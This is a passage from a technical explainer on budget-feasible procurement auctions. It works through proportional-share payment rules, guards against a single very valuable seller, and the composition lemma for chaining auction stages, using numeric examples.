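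Now suppose p bids 16. Seller r is chosen first because she offers 5/4.5 = 1.11 people per unit of money. With r in the set, p would add 11 people, or 0.69 per unit of money, and q would add 8, or 0.67 per unit, so p is chosen next. The total value is then 16, so p's share of the budget is 24·11/16 = 16.5, which covers her bid. She wins with any bid up to 16.5.

At the original bids, the buyer therefore owes p 16.5 and q at least 12, a total of at least 28.5. The shares no longer add up to the budget because the two thresholds come from different winning sets. Seller q's share is part of a total value of 24, but p's is part of a total value of 16, so her 11 people make up a larger fraction of it.

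Singer dealt with this by making B′ very small. His mechanism first hires the most valuable seller among those who bid at most B/2 and reserves half of the budget for her, leaving the other half for the remaining winners. For each remaining winner i, he compares the winning set W with the set W′ that the buyer would choose without i. The threshold for i is at most B′·m_i/v(W′), so he needs to bound how much smaller v(W′) can be than v(W).

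Comparing v(W) and v(W′) with the best affordable value gives v(W) ≤ ((6e − 2)/(e − 1))·v(W′), where e is about 2.718. The payments to these winners can therefore total up to about 8.3 times B′. Setting B′ to B·(e − 1)/(12e − 4), about 6 percent of the budget, keeps that total within B/2. With a budget of 24, B′, the amount the buyer divides, would be 1.44.

### Why half the budget is enough

Chen and colleagues prove that the buyer can divide B/2 and does not need to reserve anything. If S is the winning set, each winner j receives at most B·m_j/v(S), where m_j is j's contribution. The contributions add up to v(S), so the total payment is at most B.

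The proof uses the fact that adding a group R of sellers to a set T that contains none of them brings no more value per unit of cost than adding the best single seller in R. Because of diminishing returns, the group adds at most the sum of its members' separate contributions to T. If each member adds at most ρ per unit of her cost, that sum is at most ρ times the group's total cost.

Suppose, contrary to the claim, that a winner j could bid some b_j > B·m_j/v(S) and still win. Let T be the set the buyer has already admitted when it reaches j in this new run, and let m′ be what j then adds.

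1. **Seller j adds no more than before.** A higher bid can only delay her, so everyone who preceded her in the original run still does. T contains all of them, so m′ ≤ m_j. Her ratio m′/b_j is therefore below v(S)/B.
2. **T and j together are worth at least half of v(S).** Let R be the original winners who are neither in T nor j herself. When the buyer picked j, each of them offered at most j's ratio, which is below v(S)/B. Their contributions do not grow after j joins. The original winners' bids total at most B′ = B/2, so by the fact about groups, adding all of R would bring at most (B/2)·v(S)/B = v(S)/2. T, j and R together include all of S and are worth at least v(S). Without R, at least v(S)/2 remains.
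3. **Seller j therefore fails the test.** To win, she needs b_j ≤ (B/2)·m′/v(T with j). Since v(T with j) is at least v(S)/2, the right side is at most B·m′/v(S), which is at most B·m_j/v(S). But b_j is larger than that, which is a contradiction.

Seller j's threshold is therefore at most B·m_j/v(S).

The proof uses the factor of 2 twice. In step 2, it keeps the winners' total bids low enough that j cannot cut the value of the set by more than half. In step 3, it makes the test strict enough to compensate for that loss. If the buyer divided a fraction γ of the budget instead of half, step 2 would leave a value of at least (1 − γ)·v(S), and step 3 would let j bid up to γ/(1 − γ) times B·m_j/v(S), so this proof works only if γ is at most 1/2.

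The rule pays out at most twice the amount it divides. In the example with p, q and r, the buyer divides 24 and owes 28.5, well under the limit of 48. In the example with a and b, the buyer divides 12 and pays 4.8 when a bids 1, or 8.175 when a bids 4.5. Because the bound covers the worst case, most of the budget can go unspent even if the designer has made no mistake.

### One item of each type

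Chen and colleagues also consider a buyer who can use at most one item of each type, such as one translation and one illustration. The values of items of different types add up. If the buyer took items in order of value per cost, it could end up with a cheap, low-value item of every type and be unable to add more valuable ones. At each step, their auction therefore lets the buyer either add an item of a new type or replace an item with a better one of the same type. It compares these options by extra value per unit of extra cost. A step passes if its extra cost is at most B times its extra value, divided by the total value after the step.

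Let B = 100. One translator is worth 10 and bids 5, another is worth 40 and bids 35, and an illustrator is worth 24 and bids 20. The buyer selects the first translator, who offers a value of 2 per unit of cost, and then the illustrator, who offers 1.2. Replacing the first translator with the second adds 30 in value for 30 in cost and would bring the total value to 64. The share for this step is 100·30/64 = 46.875, so the step passes. The buyer drops the first translator and pays them nothing.

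The second translator could have bid up to 5 + 46.875 = 51.875 and still won. The illustrator's threshold is 100·24/64 = 37.5. The buyer pays 89.375 in total.

Here the buyer can divide the whole budget. Suppose a winner j replaced an item h with value v_h and bid c_h. (If j was the first of her type, both are 0.) Then she cannot win with a bid above c_h + (v_j − v_h)·B/v(S). With such a bid, her step would add less than v(S)/B in value per unit of extra cost. Every step that led to the other winners added at least v(S)/B, and her bid does not affect those steps, so the buyer takes them all first. When the buyer reaches j, the other types are worth at least as much as they are in S, so the total including her is at least v(S). Her share of the budget is too small to cover the extra cost, so she loses. In the coverage problem, sellers who moved ahead of j could reduce what the others added,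 so the proof there needed the factor of 2.

This bound still contains c_h, the bid of the seller whom j replaced. But h also passed a test, as did any seller that h had replaced. At each step, the extra cost was at most the extra value times B/v(S). Adding up these steps gives c_h ≤ v_h·B/v(S), so j receives at most v_j·B/v(S). For the second translator, this bound is 62.5, which together with the illustrator's 37.5 makes exactly 100.

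Replacements often break monotonicity, because a seller might raise her bid to avoid being replaced. Chen and colleagues show that a higher bid cannot help her here. If the first translator bids more, switching to the second adds less cost, so replacing the first becomes more attractive.

A buyer willing to pay for unused items can treat the problem as an ordinary submodular one. Jalaly and Tardos (2017) make this point about workers and tasks in *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations*. A group of workers is worth as much as its best assignment to tasks. This value is submodular, but some winners may end up without a task. If each task is worth the same whoever does it, the buyer can avoid this by stopping once the next worker would add no value.

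### Comparing the winners directly with the best purchase

The payment bound limits only spending, so Chen and colleagues bound the buyer's value separately. They first compare the winning set S with a greedy purchase at known costs, in which the buyer takes items in decreasing order of contribution per cost until the next one no longer fits within B, then spends the rest of the budget on part of that item. This purchase is worth at least 1 − 1/e of opt, or about 63 percent. The comparison leads to opt ≤ (e/(e − 1))·(3v(S) + 2v(i*)), where i* is the top seller.

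Jalaly and Tardos skip the greedy purchase, which removes the factor e/(e − 1), about 1.58. Let k be the seller at whom the buyer stopped, let m_k be the value k would have added, and take the best affordable set.

- Its members outside S would add at most the sum of their separate contributions to S. None of them offers more per unit of cost than k, and they cost at most B in total. So opt − v(S) is at most B·m_k/c_k.
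- Seller k failed the test, so c_k > (B/2)·m_k/v(S with k). It follows that B·m_k/c_k is less than 2·v(S with k), which is at most 2v(S) + 2v(i*).

Together these give opt ≤ 3v(S) + 2v(i*). The improvement lowers the guaranteed ratio from 7.91 to 5 for an auction that sometimes hires only the top seller. The next section explains this technique.

The example in which the ratio reaches 5 also shows how much value a buyer can lose by dividing only half its budget. Let B = 4. One seller is worth 1 and has no cost, and four others are each worth slightly less than 1 and cost 1. The buyer divides B/2 = 2. After it hires the free seller, the next seller's share is slightly below 1, so the buyer stops with a value of 1, although the budget covers the costs of all five sellers, who are together worth almost 5. The values in this example are additive, so the buyer could have divided all of B and hired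 three sellers in total. A designer should check whether contributions overlap before halving the budget.

Jalaly and Tardos also propose a different stopping rule, in which the buyer goes down the same list but stops before the value of its set would exceed half of opt. The bound B·m_j/v(S) holds for this rule too. Suppose j bids more than that and still wins, after a set T. Every seller outside T offers at most j's ratio, which is below v(S)/B. T and j together are worth at most opt/2, so the missing members of the best affordable set must add at least opt/2 more. At that ratio, they would cost more than (opt/2)·B/v(S), which is at least B because v(S) is also at most opt/2. This is impossible, since an affordable set costs at most B.

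Computing opt can take exponential time. A fast approximate algorithm is not a safe substitute, because a seller who raises her bid may cause the algorithm to find a better solution, which would raise the stopping point and let her win. Jalaly and Tardos therefore leave each seller out of the market when they compute the estimate that decides whether she wins.

In a large market, where each seller's value is tiny compared with opt, the buyer can relax both tests if sellers must pass both to be hired. Suppose the share test divides γB and the other test stops at a fraction α of the estimate of opt. Payments then stay within B if α ≤ 1/(1 + γ). To see why, consider a seller who bids too high and tries to win after the buyer has chosen some set T. If T with her is worth at least γ·v(S), she fails the share test. If it is worth less, the gap to opt is so large that the best affordable set would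 have to cost more than B, which is a contradiction.

If the buyer uses an algorithm that finds a solution worth at least 63 percent of opt, it can set γ ≈ 0.63 and α ≈ 0.61. The ratio is then about 2.58, compared with 3 for the share test alone at γ = 1/2.

### When an extra seller can lower the value

Everything so far assumes that hiring another seller never reduces the buyer's value. Amanatidis and colleagues drop this assumption, mentioning advertising in social networks, where recruiting more people can have a negative effect.

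Step 2 of the payment proof assumed that any set containing S is worth at least v(S). Without this assumption, the payments of simple greedy rules can grow without bound, and the buyer can also get very little value. Suppose a thousand sellers are worth 1 each and their values add up, but any set that includes one further seller, z, is worth exactly 2. Everyone bids 1 and the budget is 1,000. The greedy rule picks z first because she adds 2. No other seller then adds anything, so the buyer gets 2 instead of 1,000.

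Amanatidis and colleagues avoid both problems by building two candidate sets at once and using posted prices:

1. Assign each seller at random to one of two groups. Use the first group only to compute an estimate x of the best affordable value, and buy nothing from it.
2. In the second group, find the seller and the candidate set for which her marginal contribution is largest, without regard to costs. Offer her that contribution times 9.185·B/x.
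3. If she accepts, and the candidate set's own budget of B still covers the price, she joins that set. Otherwise she is out for good.
4. Repeat until no remaining seller would add value to either set. Then search each candidate set for a more valuable subset, and buy the best of the four resulting sets.

If z is in the second group, she joins one candidate set. The other sellers would add nothing there, so they go into the other set until its budget runs out.

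A seller's bid determines only whether she accepts, not the price, the time of the offer or the set she would join, so a winner cannot change the outcome by bidding less. Her threshold is the posted price. The buyer deducts each price from B as it goes, so the total cannot exceed B. An earlier algorithm built its two sets one after the other, in order of contribution per cost, and a seller could have moved from one set to the other by changing her bid.

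The order of the offers does not depend on costs, so a variant of the auction also works when sellers arrive one at a time in random order and the buyer must decide on each immediately.

The guarantees are weak, however. By sometimes hiring only the top seller, the auction obtains an expected value of at least opt/505, and the variant for arriving sellers obtains opt/1710. Later auctions do much better. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) improves the best deterministic ratio from 64 to 12 + 4√3, about 18.9. The best randomized ratio it cites is about 11.7, from Han and colleagues (2025).

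## Guarding against one very valuable seller

The proportional-share rule keeps the buyer within the budget, but it can leave the buyer with almost no value. Suppose B = 100 and values are additive. Seller a is worth 1 and bids 0.5, and seller t is worth 99 and bids 100. Seller a asks for less per unit of value, so the buyer considers her first and admits her. Seller t's share is then 100·99/(1 + 99) = 99, which is less than her bid, so the buyer refuses her and gets a value of 1 instead of 99. The loss can be arbitrarily large. If seller a bid 0 and seller t were worth a million and still bid 100, the buyer would still consider seller a first and refuse seller t, whose share would be about 99.9999.

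A refused seller can be worth more than all the sellers admitted before her only if she costs more than half the budget. If the buyer refuses seller k after admitting the set S, then c_k > B·v_k/(v(S) + v_k). When v_k > v(S), the right side exceeds B/2, so c_k does too.

### Taking the better of the two results

When costs are public, a good repair is to run the rule, compare v(S) with the value of the top seller i*, and buy whichever has the higher value. This fails in an auction because the sellers' bids determine the result of the comparison.

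When contributions overlap, the repair can break monotonicity. In the previous section's example, advertisement a reaches 4 thousand people, b reaches 3 thousand, and together they reach 5 thousand. The budget is 24, the buyer divides 12 of it, and b bids 3. Suppose another seller, t, reaches 4.5 thousand other people and bids 24. She is the top seller, but she is too expensive to pass the share test.

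If a bids 1, the buyer selects a alone, for a value of 4. Seller t is worth 4.5, so the buyer hires t instead and a loses. If a bids 4.5, the buyer selects b and then a, for a value of 5, which exceeds t's 4.5, so a wins. If her cost is 1, she should therefore bid 4.5, and no payment rule can remove that incentive. Singer lists among the main difficulties of submodular values that a seller who lowers her bid can lower the value of the set she belongs to.

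With additive values, a winner cannot change who else wins, so the comparison stays monotone. The payments can still exceed the budget. Let B = 100, and suppose seller t is worth 2, seller a is worth 1, and both bid 10. The proportional-share rule buys both. If t bid 100 instead, she would fail the share test and the rule would buy only a, but the buyer would choose t instead, since 2 is more than 1. Seller t therefore wins at every bid up to 100, and her threshold payment is the whole budget. Seller a's threshold is 33.33, so the buyer owes 133.33 in total.

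### Deciding by lottery

Chen and colleagues let a coin choose instead of the bids. For additive values, the auction discards bids above B and then does one of two things:

- With probability 1/3, it hires the top seller alone and pays her B.
- With probability 2/3, it runs the proportional-share rule with the usual threshold payments.

The top seller receives B even if she bid 10, because in that branch she would have won with any bid up to B. Each branch is a truthful auction that never pays out more than B, and no seller's bid affects which branch runs. The same reasoning applies to any lottery over truthful budget-feasible auctions whose odds the buyer fixes in advance. The buyer pays the thresholds of the auction that the coin picked, not an average over the branches.

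The ratio of 3 comes from a bound on the fractional optimum. Let S be the winning set and k the first seller refused.

1. The fractional optimum buys in the same order as the rule, and the winners' bids total at most B, so it contains all of S.
2. Whatever else it contains costs at least c_k/v_k per unit of value, which is more than B/(v(S) + v_k) because k failed the test.
3. It can spend at most B on these extra items, so they are worth less than v(S) + v_k.

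The fractional optimum is therefore below 2v(S) + v_k, which is at most 2v(S) + v(i*). The lottery's 2-to-1 odds match the weights in this last bound, so its expected value, (2/3)·v(S) + (1/3)·v(i*), is exactly a third of the bound. In the opening example, the lottery's expected value is 33.67, while the best purchase is worth 99. A buyer who runs the auction once still has a two-in-three chance of getting a value of only 1.

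If every cost is at most λB, for some λ below 1, the proportional-share rule needs no lottery. The refused seller k then satisfies v_k < λ·(v(S) + v_k), so v_k is less than λ/(1 − λ) times v(S), and the rule alone has a ratio of at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ), which equals 3 at λ = 1/2. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same bound for the platform that collects no bids.

For submodular values, Chen and colleagues hire the top seller with probability 2/5 and run the rule that divides B/2 with probability 3/5. Their proof starts with the greedy purchase at known costs, which is worth at least 1 − 1/e of opt. Every seller in this purchase beyond S costs more than (B/2)·m/v(S with k), where m is the value she adds. Together these sellers cost at most B, so they add less than 2·v(S with k). The greedy purchase is therefore worth less than v(S) + 2·v(S with k), which is at most 3v(S) + 2v(i*). The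 lottery's expected value is a fifth of that last amount, and dividing by 1 − 1/e gives a ratio of 5e/(e − 1), or about 7.91. Singer's earlier auction, the first for submodular values, used a fair coin and guaranteed a ratio of about 117.7.

Jalaly and Tardos show that if the buyer divides γB and hires the top seller with probability 1/(γ + 2), the ratio is 1 + 2/γ, so it worsens as the buyer divides less of the budget. The ratio is 5 when the buyer divides half the budget. Dividing all of it would give 3, as with additive values, but the payments are then guaranteed to stay within the budget only if the sellers' contributions do not overlap.

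### Comparing the top seller with the market without her

A buyer who does not want to leave the choice to a coin needs a comparison that the top seller cannot influence. Chen and colleagues remove her from the market and ask what the buyer could get from everyone else. For additive values the rule is:

1. Discard bids above B and let i* be the top seller.
2. Compute the fractional optimum of the market without i*.
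3. If (1 + √2)·v(i*) is at least that amount, hire i* alone and pay her B.
4. Otherwise, run the proportional-share rule on all the sellers, including i*.

The comparison does not use i*'s bid. If it favors her, she wins at any bid up to B; otherwise, she competes like everyone else and receives the usual payment. She can no longer become the sole winner by raising her bid, as t did in the example that cost 133.33.

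The other sellers' bids do affect the comparison, but a winner among them cannot lose by lowering her bid. Suppose j wins under the proportional-share rule and then lowers her bid. This cannot reduce the fractional optimum of the market without i*, so the buyer still runs the proportional-share rule. That rule is monotone, so j still wins.

To win, j must now bid low enough both for the proportional-share rule to admit her and for i* to lose the comparison. Let q_j be the highest bid that meets the second condition. Her threshold is then the smaller of her old threshold and q_j, so the comparison can lower payments but never raise them. Since the old payments added up to at most B, the new ones do too.

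The limit q_j sometimes decides the payment. Let B = 100. The top seller t is worth 10 and bids 100. Sellers f, g and h are worth 9 each and bid 10, 10 and 100. Without t, the buyer could afford f, g and four fifths of h, for a value of 25.2. This is more than (1 + √2)·10 = 24.14, so the buyer runs the proportional-share rule, which selects f and g. Under that rule alone, the buyer would pay each of them 50.

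If f raises her bid to b, less money remains for h, and the value without t becomes 18 + 9·(90 − b)/100, which falls to 24.14 at b = 21.75. Above that bid, the buyer hires t and f loses, so f's threshold is 21.75. The threshold for g is the same.

Paying f 50 would stay within the budget here, but the auction would no longer be truthful. If her cost were 30, an honest bid would lose, while a bid of 10 would win and give her a profit of 20. The mistake is easy to make because the proof in Chen and colleagues defines q_j by comparing the fractional optimum with v(i*) alone, without the factor 1 + √2, and under that definition f would receive 50. The limit has to use the same factor as the comparison.

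The same construction works for submodular values if the buyer divides B/2 and compares 7.34·v(i*) with the true optimum of the market without i*. The payment argument is unchanged, but computing that optimum can take exponential time, and a fast approximation is as unsafe here as it was for the stopping rule based on opt.

An exact fractional optimum avoids this problem, since higher bids can never increase the value the buyer could get within the budget, and it is sometimes quick to compute. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) use one in *Coverage, Matching, and Beyond* for advertising problems in which sellers reach overlapping groups of people. Their auction is fast and deterministic, with a ratio of 15.45, about half the 31.03 Singer had reached for a simpler version.

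A deterministic guard depends on collecting bids. Anagnostides and colleagues show that without bids, for any deterministic payment rule, there are markets with additive values where the platform loses a factor that grows like √n, because it can't tell whether the other contributors are cheap enough to be worth more than the top one. A lottery between offering the whole budget to the most valuable contributor and paying everyone who joins according to their marginal contribution achieves a ratio of 3, even for submodular values.

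### Where the ratios come from

The factor 1 + √2 balances two possible errors. Let x be this factor and fopt the fractional optimum of the whole market. Removing i* lowers fopt by at most v(i*).

- If the buyer hires i*, the rest of the market was worth at most x·v(i*), so fopt is at most (x + 1)·v(i*).
- If the buyer runs the proportional-share rule, then x·v(i*) < fopt < 2v(S) + v(i*). This gives v(i*) < 2v(S)/(x − 1), and substituting it back gives fopt < (2x/(x − 1))·v(S).

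A larger x worsens the first guarantee and improves the second. They are equal when x + 1 = 2x/(x − 1), or x² − 2x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = 1 + √2, and the ratio is 2 + √2, about 3.41.

Any bound of the form opt ≤ M·v(S) + N·v(i*) works for both the lottery and the comparison. A lottery that chooses between S and i* with odds of M to N has an approximation ratio of M + N. The comparison has a ratio of x + 1, where x solves x + 1 = M·x/(x − N). In the submodular bound of Chen and colleagues, M is 3e/(e − 1) and N is 2e/(e − 1), so x is about 7.34 and the comparison's ratio is about 8.34.

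| Values and selection rule | M | N | Chance of hiring only the top seller | Lottery ratio | Factor x | Comparison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, dividing B | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 2.41 | 3.41 |
| Submodular, dividing B/2, with the bound of Chen and colleagues | 4.75 | 3.16 | 2/5 | 7.91 | 7.34 | 8.34 |
| Submodular, stopping at half of opt, with the bound of Jalaly and Tardos | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3.56 | 4.56 |

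Both auctions in the last row need the exact value of opt, so they can take exponential time. The comparison guarantees less than the lottery in every row. This always happens when both use the same bound, because the x that solves the equation is larger than M + N − 1.

Later work has improved all four ratios from Chen and colleagues' 2010 and 2011 results. For additive values, *Repeated Descent* (2026), a paper on auctions whose sellers arrive one at a time, reports that the ratios had reached 2 for randomized auctions and 3 for deterministic ones by 2020. Auctions still need a guard against one very valuable seller. The 2026 auction of Cui and colleagues, which lowers its price offers round by round, keeps a single-seller outcome as a candidate and temporarily shields that seller from further price cuts so that she does not leave too early.

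### What the guard costs in an ordinary market

Both guards apply whether or not the market needs one. In the earlier example, the four sellers are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10, their costs are 18, 20, 20 and 11, and the budget is 100. The proportional-share rule alone pays 99 for a total value of 90.

Without seller 1, the buyer could get a value of 60 by hiring the other three sellers, who cost only 51 in total. Because 60 is less than 2.41·40 ≈ 96.57, the deterministic auction hires seller 1 alone and pays her the whole budget of 100, which gives the buyer a value of 40. The lottery gives an expected value of (2/3)·90 + (1/3)·40 = 73.3.

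This is within the guarantee, because the buyer could have bought a value of 100, and 40 is more than 100/3.41. The factor x is set for markets like the opening example, in which the proportional-share rule finds almost nothing. The buyer can see from the bids that this market is different but can't use that information, because the value of 90 depends on seller 1's own bid. A rule that used it would let her influence the choice again.

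Suppose the buyer applied the guard only when some bid exceeded B/2. All four sellers bid less than 50, so the proportional-share rule would run. But seller 1 could bid 51, switch the guard on and win alone. Her threshold would be 100, and with the 33 and 22 due to sellers 2 and 3, the buyer would owe 155.

The buyer can choose a different x before the bids arrive. Truthfulness and the budget hold for any fixed x, because only the limits q_j change. With x = 1.4, the comparison is between 56 and 60, the proportional-share rule runs, and the buyer gets 90. However, the worst-case guarantee is weaker, because 2x/(x − 1) rises from 3.41 to 7.

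The two guards do badly in different markets. The comparison can pick the top seller only if she is worth at least 1/(2 + √2), or 29 percent, of the fractional optimum, so it has no effect in a market of many small sellers. The lottery can pick her in any market. If a thousand equally valuable sellers each cost 0.1 and the budget is 100, the proportional-share rule hires all of them. The lottery spends the entire 100 on one seller a third of the time, so it buys 667 items on average instead of 1,000.

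A buyer who knows that no seller costs more than half the budget can drop both guards and still achieve the ratio of 3. Without that knowledge, the buyer can announce beforehand that it will reject any bid above half the budget. The ratio then holds only against the best purchase from the remaining sellers, and the buyer gives up the expensive seller whom the guards protect.

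## Running one auction stage after another without overspending

A buyer who rejects every bid above half the budget and then applies the proportional-share rule to the remaining sellers is running a two-stage auction. The first stage is a filter that buys nothing and only decides which sellers go on to the second. Gravin and colleagues' auction, which has the best possible ratio for additive values, also has this form. Because a seller's threshold depends on both stages, the designer has to check again that the payments fit the budget.

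Suppose a buyer with a budget of B = 100 wants items of equal value and has time to inspect only three. Five sellers bid 10, 20, 24, 30 and 40. The buyer passes the three lowest bidders to a second stage and offers each of them a posted price of 33.33, which all three accept.

Paying each winner 33.33 would use up the budget but would reward lying, as the equal-split rule does. The fourth seller, whose cost is 30, could bid 23, push out the seller who bid 24, and collect 33.33. A winner who bids more than 30 fails the filter, so each winner should receive 30, the smaller of the two limits.

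The equal-split rule's payment, min{B/k, c_{k+1}}, has the same two limits. In it, B/k is the second stage's price and c_{k+1} is the filter's limit.

### The composition lemma

A filter hands on the names of the sellers who passed, and often something more, such as a price or an estimate of the value available. It is composable if, with the other bids held fixed, two conditions hold for every seller who passes:

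- She still passes if she lowers her bid.
- Everything the filter hands on is the same at every bid with which she passes.

**Lemma.** Suppose a composable filter is followed by a buying stage that is truthful, individually rational and budget-feasible for every possible output of the filter. Then the combined auction has the same three properties, and it pays each winner the smaller of her thresholds from the two stages.

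To prove this, fix all bids except seller i's.

1. By the first condition, she has a filter threshold f_i. She passes with any bid below it and fails with any bid above it.
2. By the second condition, the buying stage starts from the same sellers and the same information whatever she bids below f_i. Since that stage is truthful, she has a single threshold m_i there.
3. She sells if her bid is below both thresholds and does not sell if it is above either. The combined selection rule is therefore monotone, with threshold min{f_i, m_i}, and Myerson's theorem gives truthfulness and individual rationality.
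4. The buying stage on its own would pay each winner m_i, and these payments add up to at most B. The buyer pays each winner min{f_i, m_i}, which is no more, so the total is at most B.

Step 4 alone proves the budget bound, because the sum of the minima is at most the sum of the m_i, which is at most B. This holds however large the filter thresholds are. If the fourth and fifth sellers in the example had bid 90 and 95, the three winners' filter thresholds would total 270, but the buyer would still pay each winner 33.33.

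The lemma extends to longer chains because two composable filters in a row act as one composable filter. If a seller who passes both lowers her bid, the first filter's output stays the same, so the second starts from the same point and its output stays the same too. A designer can therefore put any number of composable filters before the buying stage, pay each winner the smallest of her thresholds, and check only that the last stage stays within budget.

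The budget also holds if the filter thresholds f_i of the sellers who pass always add up to at most B. Any truthful and individually rational stage can then follow, because the sum of the minima is at most the sum of the f_i. The proportional-share rule with additive values can serve as such a filter, since no winner can change who else wins.

### From selling advertisements to hiring sellers

The idea comes from auctions in which the bidders are buyers. *Knapsack Auctions* (Aggarwal and Hartline, 2006) considers a search engine that wants to earn as much as it can from limited advertising space. Each advertiser has a private value for appearing, and her advertisement takes up a known amount of space.

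Aggarwal and Hartline first solve the easier problem in which space is unlimited and only prices matter. They then add an earlier stage that picks advertisements that fit together, and run the unlimited-space auction among those advertisers. Any subset of those advertisements also fits, so the second stage cannot exceed the space.

An advertiser's threshold is the lowest bid with which she wins, so she pays the larger of the two stages' prices. Suppose there are two equal spaces and the bids are 10, 8 and 5. The first stage keeps the top two bidders, who each had to bid above 5 to stay in. If the second stage's price is 6, they each pay 6. If it is 4, they each pay 5, because a bid of 4.5 would have lost in the first stage. A seller's threshold is the highest bid with which she wins, so in procurement she is paid the smaller of the two stages' prices.

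The two auctions also enforce their hard limits at different stages. In the advertising auction, the first stage enforces the limit on space because it chooses who can appear. In the procurement auction, the second stage enforces the budget because the first stage is a filter and makes no payments.

Aggarwal and Hartline point out that running two truthful stages in sequence doesn't guarantee a truthful auction. In a truthful first stage, a survivor can't change her own survival price, but her bid may still affect who else survives, and so the price she faces in the second stage. They therefore require that the set of survivors stay the same at every bid with which she survives, a property they call composability.

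The proposed first stage ignores advertisements that need more than half the space, ranks the others by bid per unit of space, and accepts them from the top until one does not fit. This stage is composable because, when the engine accepts an advertisement, the others it accepts are the ones it would accept if that advertisement were absent and the space were smaller by its size.

Kempe, Salek and Moore (2009), in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts*, brought composability to procurement for a buyer who must hire a complete team. Chen and colleagues independently reached very similar results in their work on frugality. A buyer who needs k routes that share no link first keeps the cheapest k + 1 such routes, then buys k routes from what remains. If only k routes were left, the buyer would need every link, and the links' owners would face no competition.

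Even with the spare route, the filter removes competitors, which can raise payments. The hardest part of Kempe and colleagues' proof shows that their benchmark for reasonable payments rises by a factor of at most k + 1. For a buyer with a budget, the last stage caps spending, so a poor filter reduces the value the buyer gets instead of increasing the amount spent.

Bei and colleagues used the idea for budgeted auctions, with a filter that compares sellers with a random sample of the others, and credited it to Aggarwal and Hartline. Gravin and colleagues state it as a separate lemma for a filter that removes sellers with low value per cost. (Their proof requires a seller to bid "at least" each stage's threshold to get through, which should be "at most.") In the 2025 auction of Neogi and colleagues, a winner's payment is likewise the smaller of a posted price and the highest bid that keeps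 her in the set the filter selects.

Composability is closely related to nonbossiness, the condition that no bidder can change anyone else's result without changing her own. According to *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023), Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced nonbossiness in 1981 for allocation without money. *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (Chekuri and Gamzu, 2009) describes how the two conditions are related. Composability restricts only what winners can change, so a composable mechanism is nonbossy if losers also cannot change the outcome while they keep losing.

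Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2024), in a paper also titled *Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, explain that this lets a designer handle truthfulness and value separately from the payment limit. They show that a truthful auction can be turned into a budget-feasible one, losing only a further constant factor, if it finds a valuable set whose costs fit the budget and its winners cannot change the winning set.

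### What goes wrong without composability

The greedy rule for overlapping contributions is truthful on its own, but using it to filter sellers for a later stage can make the combined auction untruthful. In the earlier example, advertisement a reaches 4 people, b reaches 3, and together they reach 5. Suppose the budget is 24, b bids 3, and a's true cost is 1. The filter is the greedy rule, run with a budget of 12. The buying stage then offers each survivor a posted price of 12 if the survivors together reach at least 5 people, and otherwise buys nothing. For any fixed set of survivors, the buying stage is truthful and spends at most 24.

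If a bids 1, only she passes the filter, as before. She reaches only 4 people, so the buyer buys nothing and she earns nothing.

If a bids 4.5, both sellers pass the filter and sell. Seller a's filter threshold is 4.8 and her price in the buying stage is 12, so she receives 4.8 and profits 3.8 by lying. Seller b's filter threshold is again 3.375, so the buyer spends 8.175, far below the budget.

The budget proof still holds here because it doesn't rely on composability. Payments of min{f_i, m_i} always add up to at most what the buying stage would have paid. But they are no longer threshold payments. Seller a wins with a bid of 4.5 but loses with a bid of 1, so the combined rule is not monotone, and no payments can make the rule truthful.

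In other cases the combined rule stays monotone, but the true thresholds break the budget. Suppose B = 100 and two sellers, a and b, always pass. If a bids at most 50, the buyer offers each of them 50. If a bids more, the buyer offers her 90 and b 10, to avoid losing an expensive seller. Both pairs of prices add up to 100. But a sells at any bid up to 90, so her threshold is 90 even when she bids 10. At that bid, b's threshold is 50, and the buyer owes 140. If the buyer instead pays a the 50 it offered, the budget holds, but a would do better by bidding 60 and collecting 90.

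The set of survivors never changes in this example. The problem comes from the choice of prices, which is also passed on to the next stage. Neogi and colleagues face the same problem with two buying stages, one suited to cheap survivors and one to expensive ones. Choosing between the stages based on the survivors' total cost would break truthfulness, so they choose by lottery.

### Filters that qualify

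The simplest composable filter sets a cap for each seller that does not depend on the bids, and passes her if she bids no more than the cap. Her bid then has no effect on which other sellers pass. Two examples are rejecting bids above B and rejecting bids above half the budget.

A second kind of stage passes on the cheapest set of sellers that has some required property, such as containing three sellers or k + 1 separate routes. Kempe and colleagues give a short proof that this kind of stage is composable. If a seller in this set lowers her bid, the cost of the set falls by the same amount, and the cost of any other set falls by at most as much, so her set is still the cheapest.

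The same argument covers a filter that weighs value against cost. For a fixed rate t, it passes the set S with the highest score, v(S) minus t times the sum of the bids in S. Bei and colleagues show that if a survivor lowers her bid, the score of every set that contains her rises by the same amount and the other scores don't change.

With t = 0.5, this filter fixes the advertising example. When a bids 1, the scores are 3.5 for a alone, 1.5 for b alone and 3 for both. When a bids 4.5, they are 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25. In both cases a passes alone. She fails only if she bids above 5, because b alone then scores more. She can no longer bring b in by bidding higher. However, the buying stage with a target of 5 people now buys nothing whatever she bids, so the buyer also needs a better second stage.

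Both arguments rely on the exact optimum, so replacing it with a fast approximation is unsafe here, as it was for the tests based on opt. Some approximate filters, such as ranking advertisements by bid per unit of space, are composable, but each needs its own proof of composability.

If two sets tie for the best score and the solver returns whichever it finds first, a survivor who belongs to both may be able to change the choice by altering her bid slightly. Bei and colleagues prevent this by going through the sellers in a fixed order and computing the best score with and without each one available. If the two scores are equal, they drop that seller for good, and otherwise they keep her. The remaining set is always the same, whichever solver is used.

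A monotone filter can still reward a seller for bidding below her cost. Suppose a buyer passes everyone who bids at most the average, then offers each survivor an equal share of the budget B = 30. Three sellers bid 16, 20 and 27, and the first seller's bid is her true cost. The average is 21, so two sellers pass, and the first refuses her offer of 15. If she bids 10 instead, the average falls to 19, she passes alone, and her offer is 30. Her filter threshold is 23.5, so the formula pays her 23.5, the lower of the two amounts, and she makes a profit of 7.5.

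Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in frugal hiring. A different pruning process would have given an optimal ratio if everyone bid honestly, but it was not even monotone.

### Other ways to combine two auctions

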